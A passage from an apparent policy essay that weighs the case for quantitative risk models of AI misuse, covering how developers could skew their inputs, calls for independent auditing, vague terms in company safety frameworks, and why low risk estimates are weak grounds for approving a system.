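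The numbers are also easy to influence. A developer that wanted approval could replace human experts with simulated ones and still truthfully say that it had followed a published method. Workshop participants therefore wanted independent organisations to check the models, and did not want any organisation to both advise and audit the same developer.

### The case for using them

The best reply is that companies and governments already make these judgments, usually without showing them. Jackson and Raman's review of AI companies' safety frameworks found limits that depend on words, such as "meaningful" and "significant", that the frameworks don't clearly define. A company that decides its system gives attackers no "meaningful" help has made an estimate, but outsiders can't tell whether "meaningful" means an increase of 5% or 500%.

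Explicit estimates are easier to correct. A specialist who thinks 65% is too low for how often criminals spread through a small company's computer network can say so, and the modeller can calculate the effect on the total. If a network predicts ten times as much damage and losses stay the same, people will have reason to doubt it, whereas a prediction of "significantly more" damage could fit almost any result. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* makes this argument for publishing its uncertain numbers, and compares them with early risk assessment in aviation and nuclear power.

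This reply is convincing for frequent cyberattacks, where mistakes can show up within a year or two. It is weaker for a biological catastrophe or a permanent loss of control, because the event that would reveal a mistake is the one people are trying to prevent. For those risks, a network is most useful for showing where experts disagree and which experiments would help.

A high estimate from a well-documented network gives a regulator good reason to demand more safeguards or better evidence, even if the exact figure is doubtful. A low estimate is a much weaker reason to approve a system, because the network may have left out the most dangerous path. To win approval, the developer would need other evidence, such as tests of the safeguards and limits on what the system can do.
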